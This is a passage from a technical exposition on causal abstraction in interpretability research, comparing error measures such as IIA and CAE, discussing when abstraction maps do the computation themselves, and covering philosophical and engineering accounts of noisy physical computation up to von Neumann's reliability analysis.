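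The earlier bound on the average abstraction error is linear in the training loss and holds if all the learned equations are Lipschitz. An equation is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number K such that changing its inputs by some amount changes its result by at most K times that amount. Without this limit, a tiny error in one variable could have an arbitrarily large effect on the next. The bound also assumes that the two models have the same contexts and that the factors have no noise of their own.

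Even with the Lipschitz condition, the constants in such a bound can be large. If an error passes through four equations and each can triple it, it may end up 81 times as large. The constants are also needed to convert the loss into an error, because the loss is not itself an average distance. In one experiment it averaged −0.30, and an average distance is never negative.

A bound on average error also does not help with rare inputs. If 1 1 1 occurs once in a thousand runs and the training data contain no interventions, an algorithm trained on a faultless device could learn the equation Y = 0. This equation is Lipschitz because its output is constant, and its average error is 0.001 because it is wrong only on 1 1 1.

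The theorem concerns predictions, and separate tests checked whether the learned factors mean anything. The researchers trained five small networks to recognise multiples of six and extracted three factors from each network's 96 inner units. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. The match with divisibility by three was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. The researchers note that this is hard to interpret, because a network may use another strategy that works only for numbers up to one million, the range it was trained on.

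### Inconsistency and lost information

Even with the inputs and interventions settled, the two models can be compared at different levels. Zennaro and colleagues give the example of a laboratory looking for a simpler version of its lung cancer model. A model with two variables, smoking and health, has a consistency error of about 0.385. A model with only one variable contains no useful information, yet its error is 0 because it has no cause-and-effect relationship to check against the original model.

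They therefore define four measures. Each starts from an intervention, follows one route through the low-level model and another through the high-level model, and compares the results by Jensen–Shannon distance. Translating upwards works as before. To translate downwards, they spread the probability of each high-level value evenly over all the low-level values that correspond to it.

| Measure | Starts from an intervention at the | Compares results at the |
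|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | low level | high level |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | low level | low level |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | high level | high level |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | high level | low level |

The right measure depends on how the result will be used. If a clinic's decision rule needs only a coarse health index, which may come from either model, the clinic should use IC. A laboratory that replaces part of its detailed model with one that takes less compute should use IIL, because its next calculation needs low-level results. If a laboratory has only a coarse model and wants to check it against someone else's detailed one, ISIL is the better choice. ISC is relevant when the coarse model's results have to be refined into detailed ones.

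A lamp with a dial shows how the measures differ. The dial has four settings from 0 to 3, and the brightness also ranges from 0 to 3. At the high level, 0 and 1 count as "low", and 2 and 3 as "high". For the lamps in the first two rows below, a low setting gives low brightness and a high setting gives high brightness in the high-level model. For the lamp in the last row, the model gives low and high brightness equal probability whatever the setting.

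| How the lamp works | IC | IIL | ISIL | ISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness equals the setting | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness is 0 for settings 0 and 1, and 3 for settings 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Brightness is 0 for even settings and 3 for odd ones | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.56 |

In the first row, the high-level model is always right, but someone who sets the dial to 3 and uses this model to predict the brightness learns only that it is 2 or 3. Only IIL measures this loss. In the second row, the lamp never has a brightness of 2, so spreading "high" evenly over 2 and 3 is wrong even if we know only that the dial is set high. ISC is therefore positive too.

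The last row is the most worrying because ISIL is 0 even though the high-level model is useless to anyone who can see the exact setting. ISIL is 0 because a "high" setting that is equally likely to be 2 or 3 gives low and high brightness equally often. Zennaro and colleagues warn that such an even spread may be physically meaningless. The intervention kernel of Rischel and Weichwald lets the modeller replace it with a more realistic distribution.

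IC can also be low because the high-level model discards information. If that model had only one value for brightness, IC would be 0 for all three lamps, but IIL would be 0.74. Zennaro and colleagues use the largest error over pairs of causes and effects as the overall score, but also allow averages and weighted averages.

### Ten systems with known explanations

Because the error can be counted in so many ways, it helps to test the measures on systems for which the right answer is known. Méloux and colleagues built their ten systems for this purpose. Each has a detailed model, a generally accepted high-level explanation and a constructive map between the two. The researchers also made broken variants by changing the detailed model, the explanation or the map so that the explanation no longer holds.

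The systems come from several fields. One is an adder, simulated wire by wire and explained as arithmetic on two-bit numbers. In one of its broken variants, the explanation replaces "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both) with ordinary "or". Another is a simulation of individual predators and prey, whose totals are explained by the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of such populations. This explanation fails if the animals move on a grid and meet only their neighbours. A third simulates gene activity in six cells of a fly embryo, and a broken map reads the response from cells that are not neighbours of the signalling cell. The others are the gas, two models of heat flow, a magnet, a half-adder built from transistors, a small transformer network compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502, an early home-computer processor.

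The processor has a fault much like that of the always-zero device. In the broken variants, the top bit of the accumulator (the register that holds the results of calculations) is stuck at 0. This is easier to notice than a fault on one rare input, because half of the 256 possible values have a 1 there.

The metrics that the researchers compared come from four families:

- Observational metrics check whether the two models produce the same outputs in normal operation.
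- Functional metrics check whether the outputs respond in the same way to changes in the inputs.
- Information-theoretic and representational metrics check whether the inner states carry the information that the explanation requires.
- Causal metrics check what happens after interventions inside the system.

A good metric should score valid explanations near 0 and broken ones clearly higher. After rescaling all scores to between 0 and 1, the researchers counted a score as correct if it was at most 0.10 for a valid explanation or at least 0.15 for a broken one. They chose these limits based on scores from the same benchmark, which makes results that depend on the limits somewhat less convincing. They also report how well each metric ranks broken explanations above valid ones, which requires no limit.

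Causal abstraction metrics consistently had the best ranking scores and applied to the most systems. Many of the others could not be calculated for some systems, and some gave high errors to valid explanations. One of these compares how much each input contributes to the output's variation. The researchers note that it had too few samples, so its poor result doesn't prove the idea is bad. Metrics based on normal outputs have a more basic problem, because they would miss a case like the regrouped device.

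### Faults that normal operation hides

Six further experiments use very small models, each with a fault that is invisible in normal operation or appears only under particular interventions. The table shows which metrics' scores differed significantly between the valid and broken versions over 100 runs. The Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) is the researchers' own metric.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without tests of omitted variables | Full CAE |
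|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that changes the final number of prey | no | no | yes |
| It omits a backup path to the output | no | no | yes |
| It has a wrong inner variable and a later step that compensates | no | yes | yes |
| It treats a side effect as a cause of the output | yes | yes | yes |
| It has a wrong threshold, which matters only for a value that no input produces | yes | yes | yes |
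| It treats a cause of the output as a side effect | no | yes | yes |

IIA fails to detect the wrong inner variable because of how it is defined. The system calculates m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. An interchange copies 2x in the system and 3x in the explanation, so both outputs are 2x + 3. CAE instead sets both versions of m to the same value, so the outputs differ.

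Two of the other results for IIA are surprising. IIA as defined earlier should detect when the explanation treats a cause of the output as a side effect, because copying that variable from another run changes the system's output but not the explanation's. It should not detect the wrong threshold, because interchanges only copy values that some input produces. The benchmark's version of IIA presumably chooses its interventions differently, so the wrong inner variable and the two omissions are better evidence against IIA.

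The backup path shows why omitted variables need testing. In the explanation, x determines m and m determines the output y. The broken system also has two bits that the explanation omits, and y is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of these bits is 1. As long as the bits are equal, the explanation is correct for every input and every intervention on m. Changing one of the bits exposes the backup path, because y is then 1 even when m is 0. Testing whether part of a system is irrelevant therefore requires changing that part.

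The evidence for this comes almost entirely from the two small models with omitted variables. Most of the ten larger systems have none to test. One appendix lists the adder and the gene network as exceptions, but another says the adder has no omitted variables.

It also matters which variables count as omitted. The adder's inner gate wires do not appear in the explanation, but the researchers label them "internal" and exempt them from the test. This is reasonable, because even a faultless device fails if its inner wire may be set while the high-level model has no S, as shown earlier. But the exemption relies on the modeller to know which wires merely carry effects the explanation describes and which add effects of their own. For a poorly understood network, this distinction is part of what the test is supposed to reveal.

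### The Causal Abstraction Error

CAE compares the same two routes as the earlier measures and averages the result:

CAE = average over u and i of D(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

D measures how much the two results differ on the variables of interest. The error is the average of D over contexts u and low-level interventions i, including interventions on variables that the high-level model omits. An intervention on an omitted variable translates into no intervention at the high level, so any effect it has on the translated result adds to the error.

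There are two ways to draw the interventions. The top-down version first decides at random how many high-level variables to set, then which ones and to what values, and finally picks a low-level state that translates into those values. The bottom-up version draws a low-level intervention and translates it into a high-level one. Both versions give an error of 0 for the same models, but their errors can otherwise differ. Apart from the omitted variables, they resemble ISIL and IC, but they take the average error instead of the worst case. When a model is simplified in several steps, the overall CAE error is also at most the sum of the errors of the steps, provided that D is a suitable distance and the distributions of interventions at the different levels are compatible.

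Drawing intervention values at random undoes the reversal from the beginning of this section. Suppose we apply the top-down version to the three devices, count only wrong outputs, and never intervene on the output itself. When each input is 1 with probability 0.1, the noisy device has a CAE of 0.02, the always-zero device 0.13 and the regrouped device 0.14. The always-zero device's error is more than a hundred times what it is in normal use, because random interventions produce many more situations in which the model outputs 1.

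Scores of 0.13 and 0.14 fall between the benchmark's limits, too high for a valid explanation and too low for a broken one. If all inputs are equally probable, the scores become 0.20 and 0.16, and both devices count as broken even though nothing inside them has changed.

### When 30 interventions are enough

For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough to distinguish valid from broken explanations almost every time, and the scores had largely stabilized by then. The gas needed more interventions because its simulated measurements vary considerably from run to run.

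The number of interventions needed to find a fault doesn't depend directly on the size of the system. If a fault shows up under a fraction p of interventions, testing about 3/p of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so 30 are enough if p is about 0.1 or more. In the example above, 30 random interventions have a 98% chance of exposing the always-zero device, compared with only 3% for 30 normal runs.

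Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on transformers compiled to rank the numbers in a list. They used a wrong explanation that gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest, which happens in one in ℓ lists of length ℓ. As they increased ℓ from 2 to 15, the number of interventions needed rose roughly in proportion to ℓ, as expected.

Detecting a fault is easier than measuring a small error rate. At a flip rate of 0.02, thirty runs of the noisy device show no error about 55% of the time, so a test of that size often can't distinguish this rate from 0. The detection results also come from comparing many scores for a broken explanation with many scores for its valid counterpart. A researcher with a single proposed explanation has no valid counterpart and must decide from the score alone.

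Testing omitted variables can also make a broken system harder to detect. In the experiment with the wrong threshold, these tests sometimes pushed the valid system into unusual states and raised its error, which narrowed the gap between the valid and broken versions.

### What hand-built tests leave unsettled

Méloux and colleagues chose the systems, faults and interventions, and also proposed the winning metric. They designed the six small experiments around the kinds of failure that causal abstraction is meant to catch, so CAE's perfect record there shows that it works as intended but doesn't show that it would catch unanticipated faults. They acknowledge their design choices are debatable and suggest adding systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations.

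In the benchmark, the correct map between the levels is known, but for a language model researchers have to find it, and CAE only evaluates the map they propose. All the high-level models in the reported tests are deterministic, so the results don't show how well the metric handles probabilistic explanations.

Many of the broken variants are far from correct. In one version of the adder, each wire should be within 0.1 of 0 or 1, but the researchers add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Added to an otherwise correct voltage, this noise puts about four in five readings outside the permitted range. A metric that rejects this adder may still be unreliable for a device that is wrong in 2% of runs.

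## Can a good score be had too cheaply?

The measures described so far assume a fixed abstraction map. A researcher who is free to choose the map can often find one that reduces the error to zero, even for a device that performs none of the computation in the high-level model.

Suppose that, for the always-zero device, τ takes A, B, C and S from their usual wires but does not use the output wire, and instead sets Y to 1 exactly when a, b and c are all high. If we set only the inputs, the translated state of the device always matches the model, so the error is 0, even though the device outputs 0 on every input. The map is computing "A and B and C" itself. If it also computed S, three loose wires without any gates would have an error of 0 too.

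A constructive map can't do this, because Y would have to share the wires a, b and c with A, B and C. The trick also fails if interventions on Y are allowed, because no state of the device translates into a high-level state with A = 0 and Y = 1.

### The rock that computes

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system performs a computation if we can map its physical states to computational states so that the transitions match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates this with a rock in the morning sun. The rock's temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, the same sequence as a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input.

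Other patterns work as well as 0101. In 1988, Putnam argued that every open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. An open system is exposed to outside influences, and Putnam assumed that such a system is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can then list the system's states in order and write the successive states of any automaton beside them. Each automaton state labels all the physical states beside it. Because no physical state recurs, none needs two labels, and the transitions match by construction.

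David Chalmers replied that such a list covers only the states that happened to occur. An automaton's rules also determine what would have happened from other states and on other inputs, so the mapping must hold for those too. The rock fails this test because, if we put it in state T in the evening, it may well cool down instead of going to T+1.

This requirement still does not exclude the map that reads Y off the input wires, because that map would have given Y = 1 had the inputs been 1 1 1. But Chalmers also required the physical system to have a separate component for each component of the computation, which does exclude the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on his reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, using causal abstraction to define precisely what it means for the causal relations among the components to match.

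### Carving up the same system differently

A neural network may not represent each high-level variable in separate components, so distributed alignment search rotates the network's state first. Geiger and colleagues describe a more general operation, translation, which redescribes a system in terms of new variables. States in the old and new variables correspond one to one, so no information is lost. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction of the system under a suitable translation.

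They give two circuits as an example. In the first, B₁ records whether the inputs A₁ and A₂ are equal, B₂ records whether A₃ and A₄ are equal, and the output C records whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. In the second, D₁ is the same as B₁, D₂ already holds the final answer, and C copies D₂. The second circuit has no variable for whether A₃ and A₄ are equal, but we can recover B₂, which is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Replacing D₂ with B₂ turns the second circuit into the first. Intervening on B₂ then means setting D₂ by a rule instead of to a fixed value. To set B₂ to 1, for example, we make D₂ equal to D₁.

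But if any translation is allowed, the always-zero device passes again. We keep the usual readings for A, B, C and S, and read Y from the output wire, but flip that reading whenever m and c are both high. This translation is valid because we can always work back from Y to the state of the output wire. The output wire is always low, so Y is 1 exactly when S and C are both 1, as in the model. The match also holds under interventions on Y. For do(Y = 0), we set the output wire high if m and c are both high, and low otherwise.

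The same method works for any gate, because we can flip a reading whenever the device's gate and the model's gate would give different values. It also makes the regrouped device match the model with S exactly. Geiger and colleagues warn more generally that looser limits on the mapping may admit too many claims about what a system represents.

One safeguard is to fix how we read the inputs and outputs before looking for a map. A lamp connected to the output wire of the always-zero device stays dark, no matter how someone translates the wire's state.

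### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this safeguard is not enough. They fix the readings of inputs and outputs but let the map redescribe each inner layer of a network by any function that has an inverse. Distributed alignment search does the same thing with rotations only. Their theorem states that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network on every interchange intervention, so IIA is 100%. The assumptions are:

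- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

A small device shows how the proof works. It reads its three inputs as a binary number from 0 to 7 and puts that many volts on each of two inner wires. It outputs 1 if the first wire is above 6.5 volts. The device is right on every input, but it never computes "A and B". If we treat the first wire as S, its IIA is 87.5%, which is no better than always answering 0.

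Now let the map leave the eight ordinary states unchanged and assign the first coordinate to S. Copying S from the source 1 1 0 into the base 0 0 1 gives the coordinates (6, 1). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which voltages it stands for. Under the model, the output should be 1, because S is 1 in the source and C is 1 in the base. We therefore pick a state with the first wire above 6.5 volts, such as 8 volts and 1 volt. We do the same for all 56 pairs in which base and source differ, choosing a different state for each pair. Seven of these states lead to an output of 1 and the other 49 lead to 0.

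The IIA is now 100% because the map contains a table of the model's answers. A map with a different table would also give an IIA of 100% for an inner variable "B and C".

In the general proof, each coordinate stores the whole input, as each wire does here. This is possible because only countably many states arise, while a single real-valued unit can take uncountably many values. The unused states leave room for the table.

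The regrouped device has a layer that loses information. Its last gate receives only a and m, which are the same for the inputs 1 0 0 and 1 1 0, although S is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. No map of that layer can therefore recover S. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks rarely lose information in this way. They prove that a transformer with random weights keeps all the information with probability 1, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same inner state.

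### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map in experiments: one that selects groups of units, one that rotates the layer, and one that passes it through an invertible neural network, which can bend the space as well as rotate it.

The first task was to say whether two pairs of objects match, as in the earlier test of distributed alignment search. For the model that first checks each pair for equality, IIA was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, but fell substantially in the third layer with rotations. A reader who saw only the rotation results could easily take this drop to mean that the network had stopped storing the two equalities by then. Non-linear maps also gave an IIA above 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

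For the hypothesis that the inner variable stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map, despite the theorem. A non-linear map fitted to only 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%. The information seems to be in the network, and the map was probably too small to hold the table it needed. Practical non-linear maps are therefore much less powerful than those in the proof.

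The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence about two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. In the high-level model, an inner variable records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps gave an IIA of 100% for untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, while guessing between the two names would give about 50%.

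These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained Pythia can't do that, so the answers must come from the map. But when the researchers repeated the test on five versions of the largest model, they failed to find a good map for one of them, which they attributed to insufficient tuning.

In a third experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The task was to decide whether "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true, where P, Q and R each say whether two objects are equal. One algorithm first computes "P and Q" and "Q and R". The other first computes two different values, Q and "P or R". Both algorithms always give the same answer, like the original and regrouped versions of the three-input circuit. The researchers trained two networks, one to follow each algorithm, by rewarding each network for matching its algorithm after interchanges.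 The table shows approximate IIA from the second layer on.

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA with rotations | IIA with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | the same | 100% | about 100% |
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Q, "P or R" | 75% | almost 100% |
| Q, "P or R" | the same | 100% | 100% |
| Q, "P or R" | "P and Q", "Q and R" | 65% | 100% |

Rotations identify the right algorithm in both networks. Non-linear maps are more flexible and get higher scores, but they give less information because they can't distinguish the two networks.

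### Who decides which maps are allowed?

The third experiment gives a good reason for allowing only rotations. So does the largest Pythia model, where IIA with rotations rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while IIA with the most complex non-linear map was near 100% from the start. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this reasoning is circular if we want to find out how networks store information. Rotations give the right answer only if the network stores its variables in a way that rotations can separate. They are inclined to believe it does here, but say they can't justify this formally. Even with rotations, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so rotations, like non-linear maps, may be performing part of the task themselves.

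A limit can also exclude systems that should pass. No rotation can find B₂ in the second of the two circuits above, even if its wires carry continuous voltages and C is 1 whenever D₂ is above a threshold. After an interchange of rotated coordinates, D₂ is the sum of one part from the base and one part from the source. C should be 1 if B₁ in the base equals B₂ in the source, but no threshold on such a sum can test whether two bits are equal. By the standard of Geiger and colleagues, the limit therefore rejects a real implementation. But the circuit has no B₂ wire, so an engineer who wants to connect something to one would say the limit is right to reject it.

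Sutter and colleagues cite research that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix inside language models. The circle doesn't count against rotations, because it lies in a plane and a rotation can separate a whole plane from the rest of the layer. The choice of limit matters most for variables that are mixed together, as D₁ and D₂ are.

Another proposal, by Anderson and Piccinini and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires each physical state that stands for a computational state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as that computational state does. The rock fails because we can also tell from its temperature how far along the sequence it is. If we apply the condition to each variable separately, the device with the two inner wires fails too. Both 6 and 7 volts stand for S = 1, but from 7 volts we can also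 tell that C is 1 and so what the output will be.

Applied strictly, this condition would reject some hardware that works correctly. Suppose the inner wire of a faultless device carried 5.00 volts when c is high and 4.99 when c is low. Its exact voltage would reveal C, even though the last gate responds the same way to both voltages. The condition therefore needs a tolerance, which someone also has to choose.

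### Testing the map on something new

A table of answers is useless for cases it doesn't contain, so we can check for one by fitting the map to some interventions and testing it on others. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused the names from the sentences the map was fitted to. A further test on the largest Pythia model used different names, and the researchers found no map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still reached 100% and rotations scored reasonably high, so the new names didn't make the test impossible. Together, these results suggest that the untrained model's earlier perfect score depended on familiar names, though the test covered only one model and one layer.

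Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about admissible maps are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. But it is hard to decide how much the test cases must differ from those used for fitting. The untrained model still scored well on new sentences and was exposed only when the names were new. In the experiment with the two algorithms, the wrong algorithm passed even though all the test inputs were freshly drawn. A third of the interventions used for fitting had set both inner variables together, so the map had already been fitted to such combinations. Leaving them out of the fitting would have made the test harder, but it's unclear whether it would have distinguished the two algorithms.

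A harder test can also fail a network that does use the algorithm. A map fitted to ten names may fail on an eleventh only because ten were too few to fit it well. Failure on new cases is strong evidence against the map, but it is evidence that the network doesn't use the algorithm only if the same procedure succeeds on a comparable network known to use it.

### Charging for a complicated map

We could penalise complicated maps instead of banning them. The encyclopedia mentions Millhouse's proposal to prefer mappings that a short computer program can carry out. Researchers who train classifiers to read variables out of networks have faced the same trade-off for years. They have tried measuring how much a classifier can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and scoring it by the length of its description, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the matter.

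Plotting IIA against the complexity of the map avoids having to choose how heavily to penalize complexity. For the largest Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers gave almost perfect IIA at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity needed for a good score fell as the model learned the task, which a single IIA figure would not show.

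However, a map's complexity alone is a poor guide to whether the map is doing the low-level system's work. The map that gives the always-zero device a good score needs only one AND gate and a rule for flipping a bit, while a rotation of 1,000 units has 499,500 adjustable angles. A penalty on size would therefore penalize a legitimate rotation far more than the map that does the device's work. A better test is how much of the high-level model the map could compute by itself, and here the extra AND gate is the model's entire last step. For a large network, we can't determine this by inspecting the map, but we can run the same search on an untrained copy. If the copy scores as high as the trained network, the score is not evidence of what training has produced.

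### What to report with an error figure

The largest Pythia model can reach an IIA of 100% with an eight-layer map tested on familiar names, but the untrained model then does just as well, so the score is not evidence about the trained model. The same score is evidence when it comes from a simpler map tested on new names, because the untrained model fails that test.

Anyone who reports an error should therefore state which maps the search allowed, how complex the chosen map is, and whether the interpretation of inputs and outputs was fixed beforehand. They should also state which interventions they used to fit the map and how the test interventions differed. The most useful additional figures are the scores the same procedure gives an untrained network and a rival algorithm with the same outputs. For a hand-built circuit with a constructive map, most of this fits in one sentence. For a language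 model, it may take more work than measuring the error, but without it a reader can't tell whether the network or the map did the computing.

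## How much noise can a physical device carry and still compute a function?

Fixing a simple map in advance prevents the map from performing the computation itself, but the device can still make errors because voltages drift and parts misfire. The noisy device is wrong in 2% of runs, yet it still seems to compute "A and B and C". Most of the comparisons so far were between two models, whereas deciding whether a device computes a function means comparing a physical object with a mathematical one.

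### A square that closes to within ε

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, picture this comparison as a square. The top edge is an abstract rule, such as binary addition, which takes 01 and 10 to 11. The bottom edge is what happens in the hardware, where one pattern of voltages turns into another. The two sides are the representation, which reads a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Two routes lead from the initial physical state to an abstract result:

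1. Represent the initial state abstractly and apply the rule. Call the result m′.
2. Let the device run and then represent its final state. Call the result m.

The square commutes exactly if m′ = m. Horsman and colleagues require only that |m′ − m| < ε, to allow for measurement error and the limits of models.

These are the same two routes as in the exact condition for causal abstraction, except that we can't calculate the second one and have to measure it by running the device. How large ε can be depends on what the result is for. A student measuring the energy levels of a well-studied superconducting circuit can accept a larger ε than a team testing whether it has found the Higgs boson.

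In an experiment, physicists follow both routes and compare the results. Someone who uses a computer follows only the physical route, because she doesn't have the answer yet. If she divides a £50 restaurant bill by six on her phone, she doesn't also work it out on paper. She relies on the two routes agreeing, even though nobody may ever have checked that they do for that input.

Horsman and colleagues therefore require a well-tested theory of the device before anyone uses it as a computer. For a digital machine, engineers test each type of gate, alone and in combination, and use the theory to extend the results to untested programs. If ε is too large, people may redesign the device, which is engineering, or revise the theory, which is an experiment. On this account, the device is not yet computing in either case.

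A device can also fail this standard without being noisy. Soap films, which are often described as computing the shortest network that connects a set of points, sometimes settle into a shape that is shorter than all similar shapes but not the shortest overall.

### Who decides what is close enough?

Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, objects that nothing in the account objectively determines how to measure the distance between m′ and m, or how small ε must be. He also finds it unclear what "confidence" in a theory means when the user isn't human, a case the account allows.

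The first point resembles the earlier dispute about metrics on states and can be answered the same way. Once someone has stated the distance and the tolerance, whether the device meets them is a matter of fact. Whether the noisy device computes "A and B and C" with a 2% error rate doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, but whether 2% is good enough does.

Fletcher's other main objection is that the account puts no limits on how users may encode problems and decode answers, so a rock with enough distinct states could compute anything. Horsman and colleagues had already excluded representations chosen after the fact, since a device read that way can't be used to predict anything. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018) add, in a later reply that Fletcher reports from *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, that whoever matches the rock's states to a table of answers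 has done all the computing while setting up the representation.

Fletcher shares this intuition but finds nothing in the theory that excludes such representations. He argues that counting the work that went into a representation wouldn't help, because engineers also use computers to design ordinary computers. He proposes instead restricting users to agents who can understand the abstract objects, observe the outcome and gather evidence about the theory. Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, see a similar risk that almost any system would count as a computer and ask whether the account covers transitions that could have happened but didn't.

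A stricter ε wouldn't solve this problem, because the rock matches its table with an error of 0, which even a good processor can't do if its voltages are slightly unsteady.

A single ε also works poorly for the noisy device, because its errors are rare rather than small. In a single run, the distance is 0 if the output is right and 1 if it flips. With any ε up to 1, the square fails to close in 2% of runs, and with a larger ε it closes for every device. A tolerance for noise therefore has to limit both how often errors occur and how large they are.

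### Why bits tolerate unsteady voltages

Small errors are much easier to deal with than rare ones. Fletcher notes that when a function has discrete values, an approximate match between m′ and m can often be decoded to exactly the right value. For example, if the theory predicts 5 volts and the wire is at 4.7, both voltages decode to 1, so the error doesn't change the result.

A threshold can also magnify an error, as when 0.49 and 0.51 volts become 0 and 1. Digital designers avoid this by keeping voltages away from the threshold. Suppose each gate treats anything up to 1 volt as 0 and anything at or above 4 volts as 1, and always outputs a voltage within half a volt of either 0 or 5. A disturbance of up to half a volt on the connecting wire then can't change whether the next gate treats the voltage as 0 or 1. That gate outputs its own voltage close to 0 or 5, so the disturbance isn't passed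 on.

This last step is called restoration, and long computations depend on it. Suppose a wire should carry 5 volts for 1 and 0 volts for 0, with a threshold at 2.5 volts. Suppose also that each of 100 steps adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of half a volt.

| Treatment of the voltage | Chance that the bit is wrong after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Pass it on unchanged and apply the threshold once, at the end | about 31% |
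| Reset it to 0 or 5 volts after every step | about 0.003% |

In the first row, the summed disturbances have a standard deviation of 5 volts, twice the distance to the threshold. In the second row, an error occurs only if a single disturbance exceeds 2.5 volts, which is five standard deviations.

Restoration also makes an intervention's effect depend less on how it is carried out. In a restoring circuit, setting the inner wire to 4.2 volts has the same effect on the output as setting it to 4.9. A coarse map from voltages to bits can be nearly exact because the next gate discards the same difference that the map does.

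Horsman and colleagues say this property allows long digital computations without small errors building up. They add that the spread of errors from one operation to the next would have to be taken into account in unconventional computers, whose squares close only up to ε.

### Fifty steps at 2%

Restoration doesn't help once a bit has flipped, because the next gate restores the wrong value just as reliably as the right one. In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated what happens to a bit that passes through many unreliable steps. (The steps here follow one another in a single computation, unlike the stacked simplifications considered earlier.)

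Let p be the probability that a step flips the bit, independently of all other steps, and let eₙ be the probability that the bit is wrong after n steps. It is wrong after the next step if it was wrong and didn't flip, or was right and flipped:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − p)eₙ + p(1 − eₙ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides shows that the distance from ½ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p at each step. If the bit starts out right, then

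eₙ = (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2

| Steps, each with a flip rate of 0.02 | Chance that the bit is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 16.8% |
| 50 | 43.5% |
| 100 | 49.2% |

The error rate approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because a second flip undoes the first. Von Neumann stresses that the result becomes irrelevant rather than incorrect. At 50%, the final bit carries no information about the first, whereas an output that was always wrong would still be useful because a reader could invert it.

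If noise can also flip bits in memory, storing a bit is no safer than processing it. Gács (1986) writes that information held anywhere during a noisy computation decays and must be actively maintained.

### Voting with an unreliable voter

Building three copies of a noisy device and taking the majority output can reduce the error. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 0.02, this is about 0.0012.

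But if the vote takes place inside the machine, the voter is a gate too. When it flips the majority with probability p, the error becomes

p + (1 − 2p)(3η² − 2η³)

| Error of each copy | After a perfect vote | After a vote by a gate that fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% | 2.11% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| 43.5% | 40.3% | 40.7% |

Three noisy devices with a voter that fails 2% of the time are slightly less reliable than one noisy device alone. Von Neumann's general explanation is that a machine with a single output wire can't be more reliable than the gate that drives that wire.

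Voting helps when the copies are less reliable than the voter, as they are after several noisy steps. It should happen early, because copies with an error near 50% carry almost no information about the correct value. If the voting gate fails 2% of the time and each vote uses fresh independent copies, the error settles at about 2.13% instead of climbing towards 50%. This works only if the gate fails less than one time in six; above that limit, the error climbs to 50% even with repeated voting.

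In a real circuit, the inputs of a gate are often supposed to differ, so a majority vote among them can't correct their errors, and the errors add up. Von Neumann's construction for arbitrary circuits alternates such gates with majority votes, and he can guarantee that it works only if gates fail less than 0.73% of the time. He notes that more rounds of voting would raise this threshold but not the limit of one in six.

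The number of gates is a worse problem. Each vote needs three separate copies of everything that came before it, so the number roughly triples with every step. A computation 160 steps deep needs about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which von Neumann puts somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

### One bit on a bundle of wires

Von Neumann avoids relying on a single last gate by carrying each bit on a bundle of N wires instead of one. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle stands for 1, and if at most 7% are on, it stands for 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

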